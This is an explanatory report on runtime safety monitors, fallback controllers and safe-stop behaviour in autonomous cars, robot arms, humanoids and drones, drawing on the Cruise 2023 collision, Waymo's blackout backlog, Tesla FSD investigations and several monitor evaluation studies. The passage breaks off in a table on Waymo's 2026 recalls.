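The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, uses a version of this design. NVIDIA supplies its driving software, which consists of two complete systems, or stacks. One is learned end to end and can run Alpamayo, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model. The other, which NVIDIA describes as safety-certified, is a classical stack with separate perception and planning stages. In its announcement of the software, NVIDIA says that the learned stack does the core driving and that the classical stack runs in parallel to add redundancy and "safety guardrails".

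Just Auto reports that the CLA's system provides "Level 2++" driver assistance from point to point. This is an industry label for a car that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to intervene. Because the driver is also a fallback, a good safety record for the car would not show how well the classical stack performs that role.

Nvidia executives have described the choice between the stacks in two ways. TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026) reports that chief executive Jensen Huang said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to the simpler system when confidence is low. This resembles Simplex. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a less authoritative source, attributes a different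 account to Sarah Tariq, who heads the company's driving software. In that version, the car picks whichever path is safest and most comfortable, usually the learned one. A system could do both, but comparing two paths on safety and comfort is different from following a rule that switches before the fallback can no longer recover.

None of these accounts explains how the evaluator measures confidence, what threshold it uses, whether it is a learned component, or how control returns after the classical stack takes over. They also don't report how often the classical stack takes over or how many collisions the arrangement prevents. Readers therefore cannot tell from these accounts whether the car has a recoverable region in the Simplex sense.

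It is also unclear how independent the two stacks are. The classical stack has its own perception software, which is better than both stacks sharing one object list. But RoboHorizon reports that both run on a single Orin chip and that the car has no lidar. If so, a hardware fault could stop both stacks, and conditions that blind the cameras could affect both. Mehmood and colleagues recommend putting untrusted controllers on separate hardware so that a crash in one cannot bring down the rest. NVIDIA's chip may have internal protections that serve this purpose, but the accounts do not describe them.

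The closest design that a company has described is Waymo's validation layer, although Waymo presents it as a check on trajectories and does not mention a second driving stack. NVIDIA plans to use its two stacks without a supervising driver. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares writes that the new S-Class will run both stacks in parallel and is meant to support future robotaxis at Level 4, where the car drives itself within its ODD and cannot count on a person to take over. If neither stack can continue, the car has to find a safe place to stop on its own.

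## Stopping safely and asking people for help

When neither the learned policy nor a fallback controller can continue the trip, the machine has to reach a safe state on its own or get help from a person. For a road vehicle, the usual last resort is a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a stable stop called the minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that the stopped car may still be in more danger than people would accept. It also argues that braking without examining the surroundings does not count as minimising risk.

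### Ways to stop a car

A car's options after a fault depend first on which of its systems still work. Cruise, a former robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, divided faults into five degraded states, from a harmless fault to a total loss of the main driving system. The scheme appears in a crash analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The first two columns of the table below are based on the scheme and cover the four states that call for a response. The other two columns are inferences from what each manoeuvre involves.

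| Response | Fault | What the car still needs | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the trip under tighter limits, then return to the depot | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Nearly full perception, planning and control | A second fault on the way |
| Pull over and park | Fault that threatens the ability to drive | Steering, and a view of the kerb and nearby traffic | Hitting someone while moving over |
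| Slow gradually while steering clear of junctions | Partial loss of the main driving system | A backup system that can steer and detect obstacles | A rear-end collision or a blocked road |
| Brake quickly in the lane | Total loss of the main driving system | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | A rear-end collision or a blocked road |

Under this scheme, the car stops in a more exposed place when the fault is worse. The danger depends on the road. A following driver who takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop from 108 km/h but only 37 m from 50 km/h, so stopping in a motorway lane is much riskier than stopping in a city street. Even so, stopping in a city street is not always safe. Brettin and several co-authors had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another car behind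 it. They judged this response unsafe under their assumptions.

What the car can safely do also depends on why it has to stop. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 possible causes, including flash ice, a lost radio link and interference by passengers. A car that stopped on the shoulder because of heavy rain may be able to rejoin traffic when the rain ends. A car with a failed subsystem might be able to drive slowly to the next exit, but it could swerve into a faster lane on the way. If the cameras on one side have failed, the car may still be able to brake in its lane, but it cannot check whether a cyclist is beside it before pulling over.

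Sometimes it is too dangerous for a car either to stay where it is or to move. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should not drive on the kind of road where this happens, even if it can handle the road when nothing is wrong. The car's operational design domain (ODD) would then depend on where it can stop as well as where it can drive. They give no accident rates to show which roads this would exclude. Their detailed scenarios cover five causes and come from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people.

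Rules for restarting also give little detail. European Union rules allow a fully automated car to leave its stopping place only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. The standard ISO 23793-1 (2024) always requires human involvement. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed restart procedure in either.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over. The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. After their light turned green, the pedestrian started to cross the far side of the junction against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

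The timeline combines Exponent's analysis with the reconstruction by Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*:

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.8 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer because something occupies the road ahead |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
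| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car, which is still moving |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a degraded state, and the car begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest after dragging her about 6 m, at up to 12 km/h |

After a collision, the software chose its response partly by where the impact had occurred, which it inferred from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors supplying that position had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, and the leg pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore wrongly classified a frontal collision as a side collision. It chose to stop in the outermost lane, a milder response than the emergency stop it should have made.

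The car moved because of a second error. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept that position as a place to stop.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Recognizing the pedestrian as a person more accurately would not have changed the response either, because the collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The software located her incorrectly and misidentified the type of collision, and pulling over was the planned response to the type it had identified.

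A much simpler check ended the manoeuvre. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, so the car entered a degraded state and stopped, although no part of the system had identified a person underneath. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 m.

Koopman argues that after such a collision, a car should not move until it knows where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone who might be under it. It should also wait briefly for remote staff, who connected within five seconds in this case. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way quickly. Waiting would have been better even if the car could not correctly identify what had happened, because a few more seconds in a city lane add little risk compared with moving over a trapped person.

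It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Koopman, citing a calculation in Exponent's report, says that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact, but Exponent's summary says the collision may not have been avoidable. She landed about 6.6 m ahead of the car, which was travelling at 8.2 m/s. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at 5.2 m/s² if the brakes responded immediately, or at 6.9 m/s² if they took 0.2 s. A car can brake that hard on a dry road, but to stop in time, its software would have had to trigger the brakes almost instantly.

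Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, quotes Cruise as saying the defect could make a car try to pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary".

### Handing control to a driver

A car can ask the person at the wheel to take over. At Level 3 of driving automation, the driver may stop watching the road but has to respond to such a request. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. At 30 m/s, the car travels 300 m in that time, so it must still be able to drive safely while it waits.

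In a 2017 driving simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s, with a median of about 4.5 s when they had been monitoring the car and about 6 s when they had been reading. A car at 30 m/s travels 135 m in 4.5 s, 180 m in 6 s and 770 m in 25.7 s.

These times are long compared with monitors' warnings. The simulator comparison by Grewal and colleagues tested alarms up to three seconds before a failure. That may be enough time for a car to brake by itself, but most of these drivers would not yet have taken the controls. A fast takeover can also be unsafe, because drivers can take the wheel before they understand the traffic around them.

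Drivers find it hard to stay alert when they rarely have to act, even when asked to watch the road continuously. More reliable automation can make this worse, because drivers get less practice and have more reason to trust the car. A driver is therefore a poor fallback for any failure that needs a response within a few seconds.

### Asking a person somewhere else

Remote help comes in two forms. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the car over a radio link. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice, and the car keeps driving itself.

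Waymo's cars send questions to remote assistance staff and can reject the answers, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). The median one-way delay is about 150 ms for staff in the United States and 250 ms for those abroad. If staff drove the car remotely with a 250 ms delay in each direction, a command would reach the car half a second after the scene it was based on, and a car at 10 m/s would have travelled 5 m by then. The same delay hardly matters for a stationary car waiting for advice about a blocked road.

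Remote staff can still give bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven US companies, found that all seven said their cars would ignore dangerous guidance. It also cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker, instead of rejecting it, and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

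None of the seven companies would disclose how often people help their cars, so it is hard to judge how much the cars depend on that help. Tesla told the senator's office that Tesla staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 16 km/h.

Remote help creates a further problem when a car uses it to go beyond its ODD. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that cannot handle a construction site and asks an operator to guide it through. If the connection fails halfway, the car is somewhere its own software was not designed to work. They propose allowing such trips only where a dedicated onboard system can still bring the car to an adequate stop, so that a perfect connection does not have to be guaranteed.

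Kröger and Brettin expect operators to make errors when they have had little to do and must suddenly understand a stranded car's surroundings, sometimes using data from the same sensors that failed.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The blackout caused a spike in these requests, so staff fell behind and cars waited at junctions.

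In March 2026, The Voice of San Francisco reported on a city hearing about the December blackout. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, and a spokesperson said just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some cars stopped more than once. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes.

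People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, in about 4% of the stoppages, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. Nearly all the other stopped cars eventually drove on, but the delay could already have done harm. Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

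Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that outside experts suspected the cars had lost mobile service. Waymo later attributed the delays to the backlog. The cause matters because extra staff can shorten a backlog but cannot help a car that has no connection.

### Why the help desk fell behind

A help desk with plenty of spare capacity can become overwhelmed. Suppose 800 cars share ten remote workers, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together, the workers can answer 20 requests a minute.

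| | Normal day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from each moving car | One every 80 minutes | One every 20 minutes |
| Requests a minute if all cars are moving | 10 | 40 |
| Requests the staff can answer a minute | 20 | 20 |
| Cars stopped, once the number settles | About 5 | About 400 |
| Time stopped per request | About 30 s | About 20 minutes |

On a normal day, cars request help independently of one another. Twenty or more requests arrive in only about 0.3% of minutes, and the queue soon clears. During the blackout, a shared cause makes every car request help more often, and about 160 cars are waiting after ten minutes.

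The number of stopped cars settles at about 400, half the fleet, because cars waiting for help make no new requests. The 400 cars still moving make 20 requests a minute, which is exactly what the staff can answer by working at full speed throughout. A car that joins the queue behind 400 others waits 400/20 = 20 minutes.

The problem can be worse on real streets than in this example, because a waiting car may block others and create more requests. Smith observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. Smith also suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have lengthened the delays, but calls this speculation.

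Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43. The public figures do not include how long a typical request takes or how many requests arrived during the blackout, so they cannot show how many workers Waymo would have needed.

### Waymo's changes and the critics

In the example, doubling the staff or halving the requests would let the staff roughly keep up. Waymo's main change reduces the requests. Wang reports that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars can cross dark junctions without sending a request. Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its emergency-line staff more training and introduced a system for prioritising problems.

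The message removes the shared cause of that particular backlog, so it is a better remedy than adding a few staff. But it also removes a human check. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution and does not say in its account how often staff had told a car to wait, so it is unclear how much safety the check provided.

Critics want Waymo to prepare for emergencies it has not yet faced. In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules requiring backup remote operations. Both favour extra permit requirements for large fleets.

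Smith argues that a car has not reached a proper minimal risk condition if it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not. By this standard, a car waiting for advice needs somewhere acceptable to wait. City officials objected that police and firefighters had to move Waymo's cars during an emergency, and the company agreed that it had relied on them too much.

ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes another event that stranded many cars at once. Dozens of Waymo cars got caught in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and had to wait for tow trucks. The event shows that fixing one shared cause leaves others, though it did not test the outage message because the cause was different. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)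 reports that the city's mayor then asked for statewide standards for robotaxis in emergencies and at major events.

### Robots that need power to stay safe

Stopping a car usually leaves it stable. Other machines need power or active control to avoid falling or dropping something. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore distinguishes three kinds of stop:

- A Category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately.
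- A Category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest, then cuts it.
- A Category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

Robot arms often have brakes that clamp their joints when the power fails, but a suction gripper may still drop a heavy part when its pump stops. A spring-closed gripper would hold on to the part, but it could also trap someone's hand. Designers have to choose the stopping method and the gripper together, and provide a way to free a trapped person.

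Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, built a prototype that slows an arm when a person approaches and makes a Category 1 stop when the person comes too close. The required distance is

d ≥ v_max T_stop + 1.5 d_brake,

where v_max is the highest speed at which the person and robot could approach each other, T_stop is the time the system needs to detect the person and send the stop signal, and d_brake is the robot's longest braking distance. If v_max is 2 m/s, T_stop is 0.1 s and d_brake is 0.2 m, the arm must begin to stop when the person is 0.5 m away. A language model helped turn the text of a safety standard into this rule during design, but it makes no decisions while the robot runs.

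Two small computers run the check in parallel, so one can protect people while the other restarts. The design is meant to meet Category 3 and Performance Level d in ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related parts of machine controls. Category 3, which is unrelated to the stop categories, means a single fault must not disable the safety function. Performance Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Duplicate computers help when one breaks down, but if both run the same network on similar images, both may fail to detect the same person.

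Legged robots are harder to stop safely because a Category 0 stop can make them collapse. A four-legged robot can often lower its body to the ground before cutting power. A humanoid has a higher centre of mass and a smaller base. If it tips over like a rigid, uniform rod of length L, its head hits the ground at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.3 m tall, that is about 6 m/s.

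A robot that can no longer regain its balance may still be able to control how it falls. SafeFall, a system from late 2025, uses a small network to predict when a fall has become unavoidable, then hands control to a separate policy trained to protect the head and hands and land on sturdier parts. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, it reduced peak contact forces by about two thirds compared with unprotected falls. This learned fallback limits damage to the robot, but a person standing where it lands would need separate protection, such as a clear area around the robot.

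Safety standards have been slower to cover such machines. ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. It also began work on a separate one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

A drone cannot stop in the air without using power. It can hover, fly to a prepared landing site, land where it is or release a parachute. Hovering gives an operator time to answer, but it drains the battery and requires a good estimate of the drone's position. Landing immediately uses less energy, but the drone must first check that nobody is underneath.

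Mueller and D'Andrea showed in 2014 that a drone with four propellers can stay under control after losing one, two or three of them. The controller lets the drone spin instead of holding a fixed heading, and uses the remaining propellers to control its height and position. The drone's sensors and software have to keep working during the spin, which is difficult for a camera-based system.

A parachute works without propellers but needs height. If a drone loses all lift and takes 1.5 s to detect the failure and open the parachute, it falls about 11 m before the parachute begins to slow it. Below that height, the parachute cannot help, so the drone has to avoid flying over people or have another way to land.

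## How well complete safeguards work in tests and on roads

Most results so far come from testing one part of a safeguard at a time. Grewal and colleagues scored failure predictors on recordings, where an alarm could not change what the car did next. A complete safeguard reduces harm only if the alarm comes in time, the response works, and false alarms do not cause too much trouble. Few studies measure all three together, and public evidence from roads mostly covers whole vehicles.

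### Errors averted and availability lost

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it rejects and how many right ones it lets through. Many researchers instead test whether a monitor can tell out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues object that OOD has no exact boundary. When they brightened a standard set of test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, but no particular step marked where the images became OOD. Anyone with the correct labels can, however, check whether a prediction is wrong.

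Their main experiment measured how much a perfect OOD detector would help. They simulated one by using the labels of 27 test sets, each with two networks. The sets contained new kinds of object, degraded images, or images altered to cause errors. New objects are the easiest case for the detector, because the network is always wrong about them. Even on those sets, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. On the other sets, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

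The 7% figure probably makes OOD detection look better than it is, because unfamiliar images were common in these tests. Suppose a network is wrong about 6% of familiar images and all new objects. A perfect OOD detector would catch 94% of the errors if half the images showed new objects, but only about 14% if one image in a hundred did.

The choice of test also changes which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors. The one that draws boxes around the network's internal values clearly caught the most errors, but it did not stand out at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Fitting the boxes only to training images that the network had classified correctly raised this monitor's average recall from 0.75 to 0.77.

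All of this evidence comes from small pictures and classifiers that control nothing. Counting errors also treats each one as equally harmful, although mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is much worse than confusing two speed limits. The same four researchers deal with this problem in a companion paper, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. They add up what happens to the machine after each prediction, using a safety score S and a mission score M. Averaged over the test cases, the three measures are

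safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

residual hazard = S(with perfect perception) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor).

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard without the monitor. For their runway detector, Dario and colleagues used the simplest version of these measures, which treats every accepted error as equally harmful. The general version can count collisions and unfinished trips instead.

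### The same monitor, scored two ways

Guerin and colleagues tested a runtime monitor on a simulated car in CARLA. In the test scene, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its detector finds a person in the danger area. The monitor stops the car if image contrast drops too low or if detections appear too suddenly to be plausible. The team ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, glare and missing pixels.

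A second test evaluated a monitor for drones that must land after losing track of their position. A network marks possible landing zones in a low-resolution image, and the monitor re-examines each zone at full resolution. If the monitor rejects every zone, the drone opens a parachute where it is. The test used 420 aerial images, most of them artificially degraded, and involved no flights.

| Test | What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Share of hazard removed | Availability cost |
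|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Detection errors in each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 76% | 0.065 |
| Car | Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 50% | 0.800 |
| Drone | Unsafe zones accepted | 0.805 | 0.195 | About 80% | Not measured |
| Drone | Safety of the zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | 34% | Not measured |

The car's monitor performs well when scored image by image, but in driving it prevented about four out of eight accidents and reduced driving time by 80%.

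Driving time falls sharply because the simulated car stops at the first false alarm and does not start again. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 6.5% of frames, the car would stop after about 15 of its 220 frames on average. A real car could slow down or resume its trip, so 80% overstates the loss of driving time. The simulation also overstates the safety gain, because it lets the car stop from one frame to the next.

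The drone results show that a false alarm can reduce safety as well as availability, because rejecting a good landing zone can leave the drone with a worse one or with only the parachute. In some images, the monitor made the landing more dangerous. Precision and recall do not measure this danger because they do not depend on what the machine does after an alarm. A response also caused harm on the road when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

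### A robot arm and three good detectors

Haider and colleagues tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated robot arm. The arm picks up a box and carries it to a target, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 normal runs. They then changed the task in five ways that were new to the policy and ran each version 100 times. They counted a run as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

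In a comparison of three monitors, all distinguished changed runs from normal ones well, with average AUROCs of 0.89 or 0.90. One measures the distance from the current state to the nearest training state, one predicts the next several states with a recurrent network, and the third, PEDM, predicts the next state with an ensemble.

To find out whether the alarms would have helped, Haider and colleagues replayed every dangerous run. They worked backwards from the drop, freezing the arm one step earlier each time until freezing prevented the drop. On average, the arm had to freeze 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change. An alarm counted as correct only if it came before the last moment when freezing worked. They set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from normal runs.

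The table gives the results for PEDM, the best of the three. A false alarm here is an alarm in a changed run that had no dangerous drop.

| Change to the task | AUROC | Dangerous runs | Preventable by freezing | Dangerous runs with an alarm in time | Harmless runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
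| Sphere instead of a box | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

On average over the five changes, PEDM raised a timely alarm in 65% of dangerous runs and a false alarm in 81% of harmless ones. The other two monitors did worse, with timely alarms in 52% and 55% of dangerous runs and false alarms in 85% and 84% of harmless ones.

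The moving box is the clearest example of why accurate detection is not enough. PEDM detected the change almost perfectly, yet it could help in only 29% of the dangerous runs. Freezing the arm does not stop a box that is already moving, so even a perfectly timed alarm would not have prevented 41 of the 68 drops. The problem with the heavy box is detection, because the monitor receives only positions and movements, which the extra weight does not affect until the arm tries to lift the box.

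As a rough estimate from the rates and the number of runs, freezing the arm at PEDM's first alarm could have avoided up to 122 of 198 dangerous drops, but would also have stopped it in 227 of the 302 harmless runs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the machine responds to an alarm. A factory might accept an arm that pauses whenever it is given an unfamiliar object, and Haider and colleagues note that a car may slow down in an unknown situation as long as it does not crash. A car that stopped fully on a motorway for every unfamiliar object would be much harder to accept.

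These are estimates, because no alarm triggered the fallback during a run. Freezing early might also cause failures, for instance if the arm stopped while holding a badly gripped box in the air. The study does show that an AUROC of 0.90 is a poor guide to how many accidents a monitor can prevent.

### When the alarm works and the fallback fails

In Tsai and Hariri's simulated driving study, the monitor went further and replaced the commands it rejected. With the full safeguard, which also checks whether the car can still finish its mission within its fuel budget, the car completed 73% of its missions.

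The 30 missions that still failed are more useful to designers. In all 30, the fallback had taken over at some point but could not prevent the failure. Only nine involved a late or missing detection, so a perfect monitor would have prevented at most nine of the failures. Dense traffic contributed to 21. In 24, the car also broke one of the driving safety limits that the fallback was supposed to enforce. The fallback could only follow its lane and slow down, and could not plan a new route.

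The safeguard did better when it looked further ahead:

| Steps predicted | Missions completed | Times the fallback acted per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 |

With a short horizon, the monitor intervened often but too late to help. With a four-step horizon, it intervened a third as often and saved many more missions, but it also rejected 8% of acceptable commands in runs without faults. The 8% figure appears to come from only six runs.

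Tsai and Hariri repeated the test with a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. In 36 runs per method, the policy completed 28% of its missions alone, 25% with a Simplex safeguard that checked only driving safety, and 75% with the full safeguard. However, the researchers injected only the kinds of fault that the monitor was built to check, and they gave it the checkpoints, restricted areas and fuel budget. The results do not show how it would handle unanticipated faults.

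### Two emergency stops in a car park

For *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), Aslam, Habib and colleagues fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras and lidar and staged two scenes in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany.

The design has two monitors. The function monitor compares the object lists of several perception networks and raises an alarm if they disagree. It checks only objects within a zone around the car, and the zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance, so a disagreement about something far away does not stop the car. The anomaly monitor checks camera images for scenes unlike the training data. In the full design, its alarm switches the car to a simpler perception program, which groups lidar points into shapes without using a neural network. A person in a remote control centre can also step in.

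In one scene, the team put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera network labelled the picture a truck, while the lidar network did not identify a vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the function monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. Stopping was sensible either way, because the box was a real obstacle. A vote between two networks cannot determine which one is wrong, so the test did not show whether the design can exclude a faulty network and keep driving.

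In the other scene, a person lay in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture, triggered an emergency stop and saved the recording. The team retrained the perception network on that recording and repeated the scene. This time the network recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor did not raise an alarm. This is the intended result, but it means the ordinary driving software, rather than the safeguard, is responsible for stopping the car. Aslam and colleagues do not report how the car then responded to the person. Because the test repeated the scene used for retraining, it also cannot show that the network would recognise someone lying elsewhere or in a different position.

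Aslam and colleagues describe the tests as qualitative. They give no number of trials, detection rate or false-alarm rate. They tested each monitor separately and did not test the switch to the simpler perception program. The experiment shows that both alarms can stop a real car, which a simulation could not have shown, but not how often they would do so correctly. The team plans quantitative tests on public roads.

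### Tesla's detector for degraded cameras

The most detailed public record of a runtime monitor failing on ordinary roads comes from a US investigation of Tesla. The company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. FSD relies only on cameras, which glare, fog or dust can blind. When Tesla began to remove radar from the system in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detector, which is meant to recognise when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. This safeguard works only if the warning leaves the driver time to act.

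NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. Its closing report, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

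A warning at that stage is little use. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, drivers who were already monitoring the car took a median of about 4.5 seconds to resume control. A driver who can see the fog may react sooner, but NHTSA suspects that the drivers in these crashes did not know the conditions were beyond what the system could handle.

Tesla began work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, though that does not mean it would have prevented them. Tesla has also described a new way of processing camera signals that it says eliminates the effect of glare. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or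 which cars had it.

The monitor's detection rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes. NHTSA selected them because something had gone wrong, and its report does not include how often the monitor warned drivers in time or raised false alarms. There may also have been more crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying all of them consistently.

NHTSA has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the next stage of an investigation, and the case was still open on 2 July, when it sent Tesla a long list of questions. The letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks for the safeguard's time budget almost stage by stage. For each condition that makes the system disengage, Tesla has to give the time

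- from when the obscured area first comes into view to when the system recognises the problem
- from recognition to the decision to continue or disengage
- from first detection to the driver's alert
- from the alert to disengagement.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and how many miles Tesla's cars have driven each month in each driving mode. With the mileage, NHTSA could work out how often such crashes happen, which it cannot do from the list of nine alone. It also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Radar could give the detector evidence that is independent of the cameras. If the cameras are its only source, the glare that hides a vehicle may also make it harder to recognise that anything is hidden.

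### What Waymo's crash rate measures

Waymo has the best large-scale safety result for driverless cars. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026).

This is strong evidence about the whole service, although the company did the analysis itself. The result combines the effects of the sensors, driving software, validation layer, remote staff, maintenance and the choice of where and when the cars drive, so it cannot show how much each one contributes.

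A simple example makes the difficulty clear. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over some distance and the robotaxis have 18. The last column shows what the cars' record would have been without their runtime safeguards, under three assumptions about how well those safeguards work:

| Share of would-be crashes the safeguards prevent | Crashes without the safeguards | Compared with human drivers |
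|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 82% fewer |
| Half | 36 | 64% fewer |
| Four in five | 90 | 10% fewer |

The published figure fits all three rows equally well. Choosing between them would require knowing how the cars drive with the safeguards off, which no company should test with passengers on public roads. Waymo could instead record every intervention and simulate what would have happened without it, much as Haider and colleagues replayed their robot's runs. The results would depend on how realistically the simulator models other drivers, but they would measure the effect of the safeguards themselves.

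An injury-crash rate also leaves out failures that injure nobody, such as when cars blocked streets during the San Francisco blackout or drove into closed lanes without hitting anything.

### The 2026 recalls over closed lanes

Waymo recalled its cars twice in 2026 because they had entered closed parts of freeways. A separate recall in November concerned police officers directing traffic. The table combines accounts from CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*), Rivers (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026) and Claims Journal (*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

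| Recall | Cars | What happened | Stated fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, construction zones | Nearly 3,900 | Incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May | Software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones |
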